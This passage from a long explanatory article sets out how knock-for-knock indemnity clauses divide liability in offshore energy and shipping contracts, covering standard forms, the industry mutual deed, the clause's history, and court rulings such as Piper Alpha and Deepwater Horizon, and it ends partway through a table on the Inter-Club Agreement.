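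LOGIC's contract for dismantling old platforms divides liability for pollution in a similar way (Saraceni, 2023, *The Knock for Knock Regime in Offshore Decommissioning Contracts*). The contractor covers pollution from its group's premises, vessels and equipment. The operator covers pollution from its group's property and from the reservoir, the underground rock that holds the oil. It is usually easier to establish where a spill came from than whose mistake caused it.

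A blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, could ruin almost any contractor. Operators therefore typically indemnify contractors against blowouts, other losses of well control and major spills, according to Haynes Boone's *When "Skin in the Game" Meets Uninsurable Risk* (2026). If a drilling crew's mistake causes a blowout, the operator covers the spill and the contractor bears the harm to its own crew and rig. The contractor gives no comparable indemnity in return, because the risk comes with owning the reservoir and the contractor owns none.

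The last main part of the clause covers lost income. Under clause 14(b) of SUPPLYTIME 2017, neither party is liable to the other for lost profits, lost use of property, lost or delayed production, or similar losses. If the fire in the example also stopped production worth $90 million, the operator would bear that loss too, raising its total to $292 million. The contractor would bear its own, far smaller, lost earnings. Under another clause, a shipowner whose vessel cannot work normally loses the hire for that time and owes the charterer nothing more.

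The exclusion of consequential loss has proved difficult to draft because English lawyers traditionally read the term to mean only indirect losses, those that follow from special circumstances. A platform's lost output after a fire may well be a direct loss. Reed Smith criticised the 2005 edition of SUPPLYTIME for blurring direct and indirect losses, so that a firm might have thought the clause excluded lost profits claims when some of them survived. Under a new heading, "excluded losses", the 2017 edition lists lost profits and production "whether direct or indirect", and then excludes indirect and consequential loss separately. Nordisk's *The new Supplytime 2017* says that English court decisions had exposed the shortfalls in the earlier text.

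Some of the operator's indemnities apply only within a certain area. In LOGIC's dismantling form, the operator covers damage to its own property only at the worksite, while the contractor covers damage to its own property anywhere. The operator also covers damage to other companies' pipelines and production facilities, but only if the contract names them and they lie within 500 metres of a vessel directly engaged in the work. Saraceni expects disputes over what "directly" means and over when a vessel's journey to the site ends. BIMCO's rival form for the same work, DISMANTLECON, protects the contractor against liability for damage to outsiders' fixed property in the worksite area. But unless the parties agree another figure, a negligent contractor must pay $250,000 per occurrence, which is enough to matter to the contractor but small enough for most to survive.

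### Why a missing contract breaks the protection

Suppose a crane company's crew destroys $3 million of equipment belonging to a diving company on the same platform. The two contractors have no contract with each other in which to exchange indemnities. Some contracts solve this by sending the claim through the operator.

1. The diving company sues the crane company for negligence and wins $3 million.
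2. The crane company claims the $3 million from the operator, which has promised to cover harm to its group. The operator's other contractors, including the diving company, belong to that group.
3. The operator claims the $3 million from the diving company, which has promised to cover harm to its own property.

The diving company ends up where it began, less its legal costs. Chambers (2014) describes the same circle of claims and notes that a contractor who can foresee it is unlikely to sue, which means the chain of indemnities can protect a firm that never has to invoke it.

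The chain works only if every contract in it contains the necessary indemnity terms. If the definition of the operator's group leaves out its other contractors, as in the LOGIC forms, the crane company cannot recover from the operator and must bear the $3 million. If the diving company's contract with the operator has no indemnity, the operator pays the crane company and cannot recover the money. Some operators refuse to act as intermediaries because they fear this result, which Energy Voice calls being "the last man standing". Insolvency can also break the chain. If the operator becomes insolvent after the crane company has paid the $3 million, the crane company can collect little or nothing.

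Subcontractors create another gap. Suppose the diving company had hired the equipment from a subcontractor. The diving company has promised the operator to cover losses across its whole group, including its subcontractors. If the subcontract does not contain the same promise, the subcontractor can recover its loss from the crane company, and the claim passes through the operator to the diving company. The diving company then pays for equipment it neither owned nor damaged. Contractors therefore insist on repeating the clause in every subcontract, a practice known as flow-down.

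According to Chambers, Norwegian practice relies on such chains of indemnities, with wide groups and matching terms in each contract. OLF's *New Conditions of Contract for Drilling & Well Services*, a Norwegian drilling form, and DISMANTLECON both expressly put the operator's other contractors in the operator's group. A firm may still be unable to check the other contracts it depends on. The Shipowners' Club warns against "blind" knock-for-knock clauses, under which the charterer's indemnity applies only if a similar one exists in another contract that the shipowner usually cannot see.

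### The industry deed that joins the contractors

The UK offshore industry created a shorter route, the Industry Mutual Hold Harmless scheme. Contractors sign a single deed, a formal document that binds them even though they pay each other nothing. Each signatory promises the others that it will bear harm to its own people and property and its own consequential losses. If a diving company and a crane company have both signed, the diving company has no claim against the crane company for these losses, so the operator's solvency does not matter.

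Operators had already run schemes of this kind for single platforms or projects. CMS's *Industry Mutual Hold Harmless Scheme goes live* describes how LOGIC led a long consultation among operators and contractors on a scheme for the whole UK continental shelf, the seabed where the UK controls oil and gas. The scheme started on 1 July 2002 with more than 90 participants. CMS, the law firm that assisted the consultation, says two legal changes helped the scheme. The 1999 Act had made it easier to give a whole group the benefit of an indemnity, and in February 2002 the House of Lords had upheld an offshore indemnity in litigation over the Piper Alpha platform disaster.

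Membership later passed 900 companies, according to Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Oil and gas sector increases take up of shared industry tools*. Each new signatory extends the protection of every existing one. A crane company that has signed is safe from claims by the other signatories it works beside. According to Chambers, a contractor that has not signed can still sue the crane company, which may have no right to pass the claim to the operator if its own contract uses the narrow LOGIC group.

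The deed has other weak points. Chambers notes that such deeds often protect only the signatory, its affiliates and their employees, so a subcontractor has to sign for itself. Each signatory also depends on the others being able to pay. An injured diver can still sue the crane company, for example, which then relies on the diving company to reimburse it for whatever the diver wins. Contractors can ask the operator to cover them against firms that have not signed or cannot pay, but whether the operator agrees depends on bargaining power.

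The deed gives way where two contractors have a more specific agreement. The *Supply Chain Code of Practice* from PILOT, a joint government and industry body, describes it as applying where no other contract exists between them. The deed also expires every ten years. The present version runs from 1 January 2022 to the end of 2031, according to OGUK's *Offshore contractors urged to sign up to new industry liability allocation scheme* (2021), and existing members had to sign again. Energy Voice reported at the time that LOGIC's list of contacts might be out of date, so a company could have lost its protection because the notice never reached the right person. The new version also covers offshore wind and other renewable energy, hydrogen, and carbon capture and storage.

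### From car insurers to the North Sea

The phrase "knock for knock" comes from motor insurance. To avoid arguments over blame that could last years, insurers agreed that each would pay for its own customer's car after a collision.

Sources differ on where knock-for-knock agreements began. The Shipowners' Club writes that the phrase "is thought to have arisen" in the American car insurance industry in the early twentieth century, without giving evidence. Noussia and Bolourian state the American origin as fact, but Saraceni and Summers, on the page they cite, say only that the clauses first appeared in motor insurance. Saraceni and Summers cite an English case there, *Bell Assurance Association v. Licenses & General Insurance Corporation & Guarantee Fund* (1923), in which the Court of Appeal considered a "Knock and Knock" agreement under which each company repaired the car it had insured.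 The report of the earlier hearing, also in Lloyd's Law Reports, shows that the insurers disagreed over whether the agreement applied when a policy was invalid because the customer had concealed an important fact. In 1925 the British trade magazine Commercial Motor discussed "Knock-for-Knock" agreements as one way for insurers to avoid litigation.

The practice was therefore established in Britain by 1923. It may still have started in America, but the British evidence is better.

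Motor insurers could also expect their gains and losses to roughly even out, because a company with thousands of customers insured the careless driver in some collisions and the innocent one in others. An offshore contractor with only its tools at risk and an operator with a $200 million platform cannot expect that, so the contract price and the cost of insurance have to balance their bargain.

Shipping adopted the idea during the Second World War, according to Noussia and Bolourian. British ships sailed close together with their lights off to hide from German submarines, and often collided. The parties agreed that each would bear its own costs. Blaming a captain for a collision would have made little sense, because the ships were sailing without lights on purpose.

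Towage in the United States reached a similar result for a legal reason. The Shipowners' Club explains that American maritime law generally does not enforce clauses that excuse only one side. Even a tug owner with the power to impose one-sided terms therefore had to offer the customer something in return if it wanted enforceable terms. Tug owners and their customers often agreed that each would bear the risk to its own vessel.

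Knock-for-knock reached the energy industry in the 1960s, when companies began exploring for oil and gas in the North Sea, and some ocean towage contracts used it by the 1970s. In 1985 BIMCO published two towage forms, TOWCON and TOWHIRE, with knock-for-knock at their centre. It revised both in 2008.

### How the forms became balanced

SUPPLYTIME was slower to adopt knock-for-knock indemnities. The first edition, in 1975, had no such clause and favoured shipowners in many respects, particularly on the charterer's liability for carelessly damaging the vessel. Some firms added a knock-for-knock clause themselves before BIMCO made one standard in 1989 and rebalanced the text.

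Owners probably had good reason to give up the favourable terms. A support vessel works beside platforms worth far more than the vessel, so protection from liability for the charterer's losses is worth more to its owner than the right to sue over hull damage. The charterer no longer pays for damage to the vessel, and it can expect lower hire because the owner has less insurance cost to pass on. Shipowners' insurers also preferred balanced clauses and covered them on better terms. The International Support Vessel Owners' Association publicly endorsed the result, and its adoption is printed on the third edition of BIMCO's *Time Charter Party for Offshore Service Vessels* (2005).

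The Shipowners' Club writes that the 2005 and 2017 editions expanded and strengthened the clause, whereas Conventus Law says that exceptions had diluted it over time until the 2017 edition cut them back. The 2005 text, for example, excluded from the clause pollution claims and dangerous cargo that the charterer had not declared. BIMCO's Documentary Committee, which adopted the 2017 edition, wanted a better balance between owners and charterers in the knock-for-knock provisions.

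BIMCO's layout lets firms adapt a deal without changing the balance of risk between them. Part I has numbered boxes for each charter's details, such as the vessel, dates and daily rate. Part II contains the general conditions, including clause 14. Parties can list extra clauses in the last box of Part I, and Part I prevails if it conflicts with Part II. BIMCO also publishes explanatory notes. The 12 to 16 years between editions give courts time to interpret the wording and BIMCO time to correct it. A new edition does not change charters already signed.

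The LOGIC forms grew out of Cost Reduction in the New Era (CRINE), a programme the UK oil industry started in 1992 to save money. The first model contracts followed in 1997, and LOGIC took over the work after its creation in 1999. Its first board came from trade bodies for operators, offshore contractors, drilling companies, marine contractors and equipment suppliers, so both buyers and sellers were represented. According to the legal database i-law, operators such as Shell, BP and Total developed and supported the forms with contractors such as Technip, AMEC and Wood Group. CMS's *Oil and gas standard contracts go on line* counted eleven forms, from purchase orders to mobile drilling rigs, and LOGIC added the dismantling contract in 2018.

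Firms still rewrite both sets of forms. The ministry's Falklands charter adds nineteen clauses and changes some of the standard ones, and Bracewell describes many knock-for-knock clauses that are similar but differ in detail. The most contested change in recent years is a carve-out for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Haynes Boone traces its spread to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the fall in oil prices in 2014, after which operators pressed for it more often. In the worked example, such a carve-out could shift liability for the $202 million back to a contractor that has no insurance for it, depending on how a judge interprets "gross negligence", which has no fixed meaning in English law.

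## How courts settled disputes over the indemnities

Courts in Britain and the United States have mostly enforced knock-for-knock clauses when the wording was clear and both sides made the same promise. When the wording was unclear, firms spent years in litigation, and some lost the protection they thought they had. The largest disputes followed the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010.

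### Clauses that do not mention negligence

The leading case on the English presumption that a firm has not agreed to cover another firm's negligence began in Montreal, where the Canadian government had leased a dockside shed to a shipping company. A clause in the lease said the company would have no claim against the government for damage to goods in the shed. Government workers carelessly set the shed on fire during repairs. In *Canada Steamship Lines Ltd. v. The King* (1948), the Exchequer Court of Canada found gross negligence and held that the clause did not protect the government. An appeal court reversed that decision, but the Privy Council in London restored the shipping company's win in 1952.

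Lord Morton gave the Privy Council's reasons in *Canada Steamship Lines Ltd v The King*. He set out three steps for judges:

1. If the clause expressly covers the protected party's negligence, the court enforces it.
2. If it does not, the court asks whether the ordinary meaning of the words is wide enough to cover negligence.
3. If it is, the court asks whether the clause could also cover some other realistic kind of liability. If so, the court normally reads the clause as covering only that other liability.

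The government failed at the third step. As landlord, it could have owed damages for failing to keep the shed in repair even if it had not been careless, so the clause still had a purpose without covering negligence. Oddly, the more widely a firm words its protection, the easier it is under the third step to find some other liability for the clause to cover.

Piper Alpha's operator failed at that step in *E E Caledonia Ltd v Orbit Valve Plc* (1994). The operator had hired Orbit Valve to overhaul gas valves on the platform. Each firm had promised to cover claims over the death or injury of its own employees "resulting from or in any way connected with the performance of this Order". Orbit's engineer, Mr Quinn, was off duty and asleep when the platform exploded. The operator, which had been negligent and had broken safety regulations, paid damages to his dependants and asked Orbit to reimburse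 it.

The judges accepted that Quinn's death was closely enough connected to the order, because he was on the platform only to carry it out. But the clause did not mention negligence, and it could sensibly protect a firm that broke a safety regulation without being careless. The Court of Appeal therefore held that it did not cover the operator's negligence, so the operator had to bear the cost. Lord Justice Steyn asked why lawyers kept leaving out the word "negligence" after so many similar rulings. He imagined one replying that "one does not want to frighten off one or other of the parties", and concluded that the omissions tended to be deliberate.

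OpenAI's 2025 customer indemnity has the same gap. OpenAI could also face strict product liability, so an English judge following *Orbit Valve* might read the clause as covering only that liability and refuse to make the customer pay for OpenAI's mistakes. An American court could decide differently.

English judges have since applied the three steps less strictly. In 2003 Lord Bingham described them as helpful guidance rather than a code, according to law firm Haynes Boone's guide *Knocking at an Open Door*, by Kangisser, Grewal and Duffy. In a construction case over the Greenwich Millennium Village in London, the Court of Appeal distinguished between firms that cause damage and firms that fail to notice someone else's mistake. Lord Justice Jackson said that a firm should not ordinarily lose its indemnity merely for missing a contractor's defects, even if the clause does not mention negligence,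 according to Crown Office Chambers (2014).

Jackson returned to the subject in 2017, when the Court of Appeal upheld a clause excluding an engineering firm's liability for asbestos. He pointed out that agreeing not to sue a careless firm is very different from agreeing to compensate it for its own carelessness. In his view, the 1952 steps, so far as they survive, now matter more for indemnities than for exclusions. Knock-for-knock clauses contain both kinds of promise, so the steps still matter to them. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), a dispute over payment under a shipping contract, the UK Supreme Court reaffirmed the underlying presumption that a party gives up valuable contractual rights only by clear words.

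A clearly worded indemnity can pass a loss down a chain of contracts. In 1998, Shaun Campbell was fireproofing a North Sea platform when a burst of compressed air from a diesel line hit him in the back. The platform's shutdown system had released the air in error, for reasons unrelated to his work. He recovered about £338,000 from Conoco, which occupied the platform. Conoco claimed the money from its contractor Amec, and Amec claimed it from Campbell's employer, a subcontractor called Salamis. Both contracts used the same indemnity, which applied "regardless of the negligence or breach of statutory duty" of the protected party.

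In the Court of Appeal's *Campbell v Conoco (UK) Ltd & Ors* (2002), Salamis argued that the accident was not connected with its work. Lord Justice Rix disagreed because the link required by "in connection with" was about as broad as possible. Salamis also argued that its promise covered claims by injured workers, not Amec's contractual liability to Conoco. The trial judge had rejected that argument because Salamis had promised to cover "all liability" for injuries as well as all claims over them. Neither dispute would have arisen if the subcontract had said that it covered liabilities under other indemnities in the chain.

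### Piper Alpha and the blameless contractor

The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The operator was a subsidiary of the American oil company Occidental, which owned the field with three partners. Contractors had employed 134 of the dead and 55 of the 61 survivors, according to the House of Lords judgment in *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Ltd* (2002).

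The trial judge later blamed the explosion on two workers, who both died in it. A contractor's valve fitter had removed a safety valve and not securely fitted a temporary cover to the pipe, and the operator's lead production worker then let oil and gas back into the pipework. An earlier official inquiry, led by another judge, Lord Cullen, had strongly criticised the operator's maintenance and safety procedures.

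The operator, its partners and their insurers agreed on a formula for compensation soon after the disaster and settled nearly all the injury and death claims within four years. They paid more than a Scottish court would have awarded because the families might otherwise have sued in Texas, where damages would probably have been much higher. Lawyers called these "mid-Atlantic" settlements. The insurers then asked each contractor to repay the compensation for its own employees. They offered to accept 60% from any contractor that settled early, and some did, according to *Piper Alpha* by Marthinsen (2018), who handled claims for one of the leading insurers.

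Many others refused, and the operator's successor brought 146 actions for about £130 million. The parties chose seven as test cases, which began in March 1993 and together concerned more than £82 million.

The dispute turned on clause 15 of the operator's contracts, which CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals* reproduces. It had two parts that mattered:

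- The contractor would indemnify the operator against claims that the contractor's own negligence had caused or contributed to, up to £1 million per occurrence.
- "Without prejudice to the foregoing generality", the contractor would also indemnify the operator for death or injury among the contractor's employees, "irrespective of any contributory negligence, whether active or passive", of the operator. This promise did not apply if the "sole negligence or wilful misconduct" of the operator had caused the harm.

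The operator gave similar indemnities in return. The second promise was meant to work without an inquiry into blame, but under its exception a contractor could escape by proving that the operator alone was at fault. That was probably one of the main reasons the trial lasted almost three and a half years, although the contractors also argued that the settlements were too generous. The trial repeated much of the evidence from the Cullen inquiry.

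The insurers worried that the judge, Lord Caplan, who had a history of heart attacks, might die before he finished the case. They estimated that starting again could cost up to £20 million. Marthinsen recalls that they insured Lord Caplan's life, with his agreement.

Lord Caplan's judgment of September 1997 ran to 1,453 pages, according to The Herald. He found that the indemnities applied, but absolved six of the seven contractors and ordered the seventh to pay less than £13,000. He accepted an argument, which the contractors had first raised on day 381, that the operator had nothing left to claim because its insurers had already paid its losses.

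The contractors appealed to the House of Lords after losing in Scotland's appeal court in December 1999. Six of the seven test cases had settled before the hearing, and the last contractor, Norton (No 2), was in liquidation. On 7 February 2002 the Lords unanimously found for the operator.

Norton had not caused the explosion and argued that nobody would have promised to pay without being at fault. The first promise in clause 15 applied only if the contractor was negligent, and Norton said the later promise, about employees, was just an example of the first. The Lords replied that the words "without prejudice" kept the later promise from narrowing the first, but did not limit the later promise to negligent contractors.

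Norton also argued that negligence can only be "contributory" if the other party is negligent too. The Lords held that the phrase described negligence that helped to cause an accident, whether or not the other party was negligent too. The contract had not required Norton to insure against the risk, but that did not matter. Lord Hoffmann thought the risk itself was reason enough for Norton to buy insurance.

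Norton argued that clause 15 departed from normal North Sea practice by making an exception for the operator's sole negligence, so the court should not assume that the rest of the clause followed that practice. Lord Mackay accepted that the clause did not fully follow the practice, but he found the exception unsurprising in such an extreme situation. The Lords relied on textbooks describing the practice and accepted the usual reasons for it, which were cheaper insurance and fewer disputes over blame. Piper Alpha still led to a long dispute, partly because the contract did not fully follow the practice.

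Lord Bingham compared the offshore industry with nuclear power, where Parliament had decided that only the operator of a nuclear site could be liable for a radiation accident. Parliament had not restricted claims between offshore firms in this way, so they were free to agree their own arrangements.

Clause 15 did not mention breaches of safety regulations either, although the operator had committed some. CMS notes that the Lords gave this no weight, whereas the English judges in *Orbit Valve* had treated a similar omission as decisive. It adds that it is unclear whether anybody raised the point. The same operator, after the same explosion, lost under an English contract and won under a Scottish one, mostly because clause 15 did mention the operator's negligence. Even so, lawyers have since advised firms to mention both negligence and breach of statutory duty.

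### Why the contractor paid before the insurer

Lord Caplan's reasoning about insurance threatened the industry more than Norton's arguments about fault. He thought that the insurer and the contractor had made the same kind of promise to the same operator for the same loss. When two firms do this, the operator cannot collect twice, and the firm that pays can recover only a share from the other. An insurer that paid a £500,000 settlement and shared the loss equally with a contractor could recover £250,000. The insurer would also have to sue in its own name, but these actions were in the operator's name.

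Lord Rodger, who gave the leading opinion in the Court of Session's *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Company* (1999), rejected this. A careless driver who injures someone with insurance must pay regardless of that insurance, and he saw no reason to treat a contractor's promise differently. *Insurance Principles III*, on legalguide.ie, reproduces his examples, such as a warehouse owner who had to pay for grain lost in a fire even though the grain's owner was insured. He admitted that logic alone did not require this result, which rested on a policy that an insurer should not bear the final cost when somebody else has a legal duty to pay.

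In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann explained that recovery depends on whose liability is primary. If the firm that has paid was only secondarily liable, it can recover everything from the firm with primary liability. If both are equally liable, they share the loss. The Lords held that the contractor's liability under its indemnity was primary because the operator had no contractual duty to insure, and nothing suggested that the operator and its insurer had meant the insurer to share the contractor's burden. The contractor's rates also included an allowance for the indemnity, so leaving the loss with the insurer would have let the contractor keep money for a risk it had not borne. The insurer could therefore recover the whole £500,000.

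The Lords did not decide what happens if the contract requires the operator to insure the loss. CMS advises firms to describe their indemnities as "full and primary". Firms that want the insurer to bear the loss instead need to obtain a waiver of subrogation.

The contractors also had to repay the extra cost of the mid-Atlantic settlements. Another clause excluded "indirect or consequential losses", and Lord Caplan had put the extra cost in that category. The House of Lords disagreed because the extra cost was still compensation for death or injury, which the indemnity covered even if the sum was larger than Norton might have expected. A firm that indemnifies another against injury claims therefore also takes on the risk of higher damages in a foreign court.

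With interest and costs, the award came to 180% of the sums claimed, according to Marthinsen, and the insurers needed another year to divide the money. The Lawyer's *Piper Alpha case gets ready for conclusion* reported that the case had already cost £20 million in fees by the time it reached the Lords. The families did not have to wait for the litigation to end. Lawyers for the insurers said the industry was relieved because the 1999 decision had confirmed what everyone thought the contracts meant, according to Business Insurance's *Piper Alpha ruling heading to appeal* (2000).

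### When the protected firm has broken the contract

A contractor usually promises to work carefully and also receives an indemnity that applies even if it is negligent. The oil company Elf argued in *Super Scorpio II* (1998) that the promise limits the indemnity. Its drilling contractor, Smedvig, had agreed to take "all necessary care" of equipment that Elf supplied. A Smedvig employee carelessly damaged Super Scorpio II, a remotely operated underwater vehicle that counted as Elf's equipment although another firm owned it. The owner recovered the repair costs from Smedvig, which asked Elf to repay them.

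Elf accepted that the vehicle fell within its indemnity but argued that the indemnity could not excuse a breach of the contract that contained it. The court disagreed, holding that Smedvig still had a duty to take care but that the indemnities determined who paid if it breached that duty. If Elf had been right, almost any careless accident would also have been a breach of contract, and the indemnities would have given little protection against negligence.

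The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Transocean v Providence* (2016). Transocean had failed to maintain a drilling rig, and the resulting delay cost Providence, the oil company, about $10 million in wasted payments for vessels and other services. Both firms had given up claims for "loss of use", which their contract defined to include the cost of using property and services. The High Court read those words narrowly and allowed Providence's claim, which alarmed offshore contractors. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the words were clear and each firm had deliberately given up rights against the other. It also refused to interpret the clause against Transocean, because the clause was mutual and favoured neither side.

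Some contracts protect the contractor less. Seadrill supplied a drilling rig to Gazprom and sued for unpaid hire after an accident on the rig. Gazprom replied that Seadrill had failed to operate the rig with reasonable skill and care, so it could recover as damages any hire it owed. The Court of Appeal agreed with Gazprom in a 2010 judgment, published on The National Archives website, because the contract did not clearly remove the right to damages for poor work. An indemnity for damaged property does not necessarily cover a customer's complaint that it paid for bad work.

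### Firms left outside the clause

In 2002 a fire damaged a supply vessel in Peterhead harbour, Scotland, while a firm called Enviroco was cleaning its tanks. The shipowner, Farstad, sued Enviroco, which argued that the charterer, Asco, had also been careless and should contribute to the damages. Asco could owe a contribution only if Farstad could have sued it. Farstad had promised to indemnify Asco for damage to the vessel, so the case depended on whether that promise also prevented Farstad from suing Asco over the fire.

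The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that it did, as CMS reported. Lord Mance described the clause as a set of indemnities against outsiders' claims "combined with exclusions of direct exposure to the other contracting party", in a passage that Mondaq quotes. Asco therefore owed nothing, however careless it had been, and Enviroco could not make it share the loss. Asco's contract had increased the amount Enviroco might have to pay, though Enviroco had no say in it.

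Enviroco then argued that it was Asco's affiliate and so shared Asco's protection. The two firms belonged to the same corporate group, but the parent had pledged its shares in Enviroco to a bank, which had registered them in its nominee's name. The contract used the company-law definition of affiliate, which at that time depended on the register of members. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that Enviroco was not an affiliate, a result of a routine bank loan that nobody had intended.

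### Deepwater Horizon and punishment

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean was operating for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had agreed to indemnify Transocean for pollution originating below the water's surface, regardless of who was negligent. Thousands of people and businesses sued both companies, and some alleged that Transocean had been grossly negligent.

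BP argued that the pollution clause did not cover gross negligence because it mentioned only Transocean's "negligence or fault". Under a general clause, the indemnities covered even "gross" negligence unless another clause limited them. In January 2012, federal judge Carl Barbier held that the pollution clause contained no such limit. He contrasted it with the clauses on damage to the well and to equipment inside it, which expressly made Transocean pay for its gross negligence. Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part IV* (2015) quotes the provisions.

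Barbier then had to decide whether the law allowed such an indemnity. American courts often refuse to enforce a release that excuses a firm from its own gross negligence, because the injured person would recover nothing. He reasoned that an indemnity is different because it changes who ultimately pays but leaves the victim's claim intact. He therefore required BP to cover compensatory damages for victims' losses, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent.

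Barbier held, however, that the indemnity could not cover punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, a federal pollution law, because they would not punish Transocean if BP paid them. Such damages and penalties are meant to punish a firm and discourage it and others from similar conduct, as Kangisser and colleagues explain. In 2013 Transocean agreed to pay $1 billion in civil penalties under the Act.

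Barbier's distinction is easier to apply than to justify fully. It protects victims and the state's power to punish, but compensation, like punishment, gives a firm a reason to be careful, and the ruling let Transocean pass that cost to BP. Whoever drafts the contract therefore still controls part of the incentive to take care.

In 2012 the judge postponed ruling on BP's argument that Transocean had lost its indemnity by breaching the contract or increasing BP's risk. In September 2014 he found BP grossly negligent and 67% at fault, and Transocean negligent and 30% at fault, and he enforced Transocean's indemnity. The cement contractor Halliburton, which he found 3% at fault, also kept its indemnity from BP.

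Kangisser and colleagues argue that a well-drafted indemnity governed by English law can cover punitive damages that a foreign court has awarded. The same clause could therefore protect a contractor more fully under English law than under American maritime law.

### What counts as gross negligence

The gross negligence carve-outs that spread after Deepwater Horizon require judges to make the difficult decision of when negligence is gross. English civil law traditionally did not treat gross negligence as a separate category. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), Lord Justice Millett said that the law drew its sharp line between negligence, "however gross", and fraud, bad faith or wilful misconduct.

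If a contract uses the term, however, judges now try to give it a meaning. *Camerata Property v Credit Suisse* (2011) concerned a contract that mentioned both negligence and gross negligence. Mr Justice Andrew Smith held that the parties must have meant gross negligence to be something worse than ordinary carelessness, but said the difference was one of degree and hard to describe precisely. The best-known description comes from a 1997 judgment over an investment in ships, which uniset.ca reproduces. The judge thought that gross negligence could include serious disregard of an obvious risk as well as taking a risk knowingly. Knock-for-knock clauses are supposed to avoid questions such as whether a risk was obvious.

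Wilful misconduct is harder to prove than gross negligence. In *National Semiconductors v UPS* (1996), a lorry driver parked a valuable load of computer chips in a street in Milan and went to eat at a restaurant from which he could not see the lorry, against company instructions. Thieves took it. The judge said that wilful misconduct requires a person to know that an act is wrong, or to know of a risk and not care. The driver had chosen a well-lit street and avoided an area he knew to be unsafe, so he had been careless but had not knowingly disregarded a risk. An indemnity that excludes only wilful misconduct would have protected his employer, but one that excludes gross negligence might not have.

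Norwegian law restricts firms more. They cannot exclude liability for deliberate harm, and lawyers disagree about whether they can exclude it for gross negligence. After the shuttle tanker Navion Hispania collided with Njord B, a storage vessel on a Norwegian oil field, the field's owners claimed damages from the tanker's owners, who sought an indemnity from their charterer under a knock-for-knock clause. The Norwegian appeal court rejected the indemnity claim, mainly because it did not consider the field's owners part of the "Charterer's Group", according to OE Digital's *Knock-for-knock clauses may not always be what they seem*. It also held that the tanker's owners could not rely on the clause because they had been grossly negligent.

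OE Digital calls this a more restrictive approach than the English courts take. But the court relied mainly on the definition of the group, so the case is weaker evidence about gross negligence than it first appears. It does show that the governing law can impose a carve-out even if the parties never wrote one.

### American limits on who may be indemnified

The US Supreme Court set an early limit in *Bisso v. Inland Waterways Corp.* (1955). A tug's crew had carelessly towed an oil barge into a bridge on the Mississippi, and the barge sank. The towing contract put the whole risk on the barge's owner. The Court refused to enforce that term, reasoning that making careless firms pay discourages carelessness and that customers need protection from tug companies with enough power to impose hard terms.

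Neither reason applies as strongly when both sides take on the same kind of risk. In 1974 a federal appeals court accepted that a tug owner and its customer could each insure their own vessel and waive their insurers' claims against the other. One-sided terms, such as a customer's uncapped promise to indemnify the developer, look more like the contract in *Bisso*, although that decision concerned maritime towing and does not govern software.

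Some oil-producing states have gone beyond judge-made rules because legislators were concerned that oil companies were making small contractors pay for the oil companies' own negligence. A 1973 Texas statute voids such indemnities for injuries and property damage in many oilfield contracts. It allows mutual indemnities if each firm backs its promise with insurance, but only up to the amount of cover both have agreed to provide. If one firm agrees to $5 million and the other to $10 million, the indemnities are valid up to $5 million. A one-sided indemnity is valid only up to $500,000 of insurance. The statute leaves firms free to allocate the costs of pollution and of bringing a blowout under control.

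Louisiana's 1981 statute is stricter about indemnities for death and bodily injury but does not affect those for damaged equipment. It voids a death or injury indemnity to the extent that the indemnity covers the protected firm's own negligence, even if each firm has made the same promise to the other. It also stops the oil company from getting around this rule by making the contractor's insurer cover it, although judges allow this if the oil company pays for the cover.

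These state statutes do not apply to offshore contracts governed by federal maritime law, such as BP's contract with Transocean, so they did not prevent Barbier from enforcing the indemnity. Work on a fixed platform off Louisiana often comes under state law, and firms have repeatedly litigated which law applies. In *In re Larry Doiron* (2018), a crane on a barge injured a worker during a job on a gas well, and the barge's owner sought an indemnity from the worker's employer. The federal appeal court asked whether the firms had expected a vessel to play a substantial part in the job. They had not, because the crew called for the barge only after finding that they needed heavier equipment. Louisiana law therefore applied and made the indemnity void.

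## Clauses in ship charters that divide losses between owner and charterer

Charters for carrying grain, ore or oil, unlike contracts with knock-for-knock clauses, usually assign a loss according to whether it arose from the ship, the cargo, the port or an order.

Under a time charter, the owner supplies a ship and its crew for a set period or a single trip. The charterer pays hire and decides what the ship carries and where it goes. The owner's captain must obey these commercial orders, but the owner remains responsible for navigation and safety, as the insurer Steamship Mutual explains. The charterer may be a trading house that owns no ships, and it can often hire the ship out to another firm.

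If a merchant's soya beans arrive spoiled, the merchant usually claims against the shipowner under the bill of lading, a document that records the goods and the terms of carriage. The owner often has to pay first and then tries to recover the cost from the charterer. Whether it can depends mainly on four kinds of charter terms: fixed shares for cargo claims, an indemnity for following the charterer's orders, a promise about ports and a rule about dangerous cargo.

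### Fixed shares for cargo claims

Many owners and charterers of dry-cargo ships use the New York Produce Exchange form, whose 1946 edition is still common. Its cargo provisions do not make it easy to work out who should pay for a claim, according to West P&I's *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 1996* (1996). Owners and charterers buy liability cover from mutual insurers called P&I clubs, so the clubs repeatedly opposed each other in these disputes. In 1970 the main clubs published a simple formula for dividing these claims, the Inter-Club Agreement, and recommended it to their members.

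The clubs have since revised the agreement four times. They changed the time limit for claims in 1984 and redrafted much of the text in 1996. The 2011 revision covered security, the guarantee that a shipowner often has to give a cargo claimant. Previously, an owner that had given security might have had to arrest a vessel or other property to get matching security from the charterer, which led to wasteful disputes, according to a UK P&I Club (2011) circular. Either side can now demand matching security from the other if it offers the same in return. The latest revision took effect on 14 July 2025.

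The current text, the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)* (2025), would divide a $1 million claim as follows.

| Cause of the claim | Owner pays | Charterer pays | What changes the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseaworthy ship, or an error in navigating or managing it | $1 million | Nothing | If the owner proves that cargo handling made the ship unseaworthy, the next row applies |
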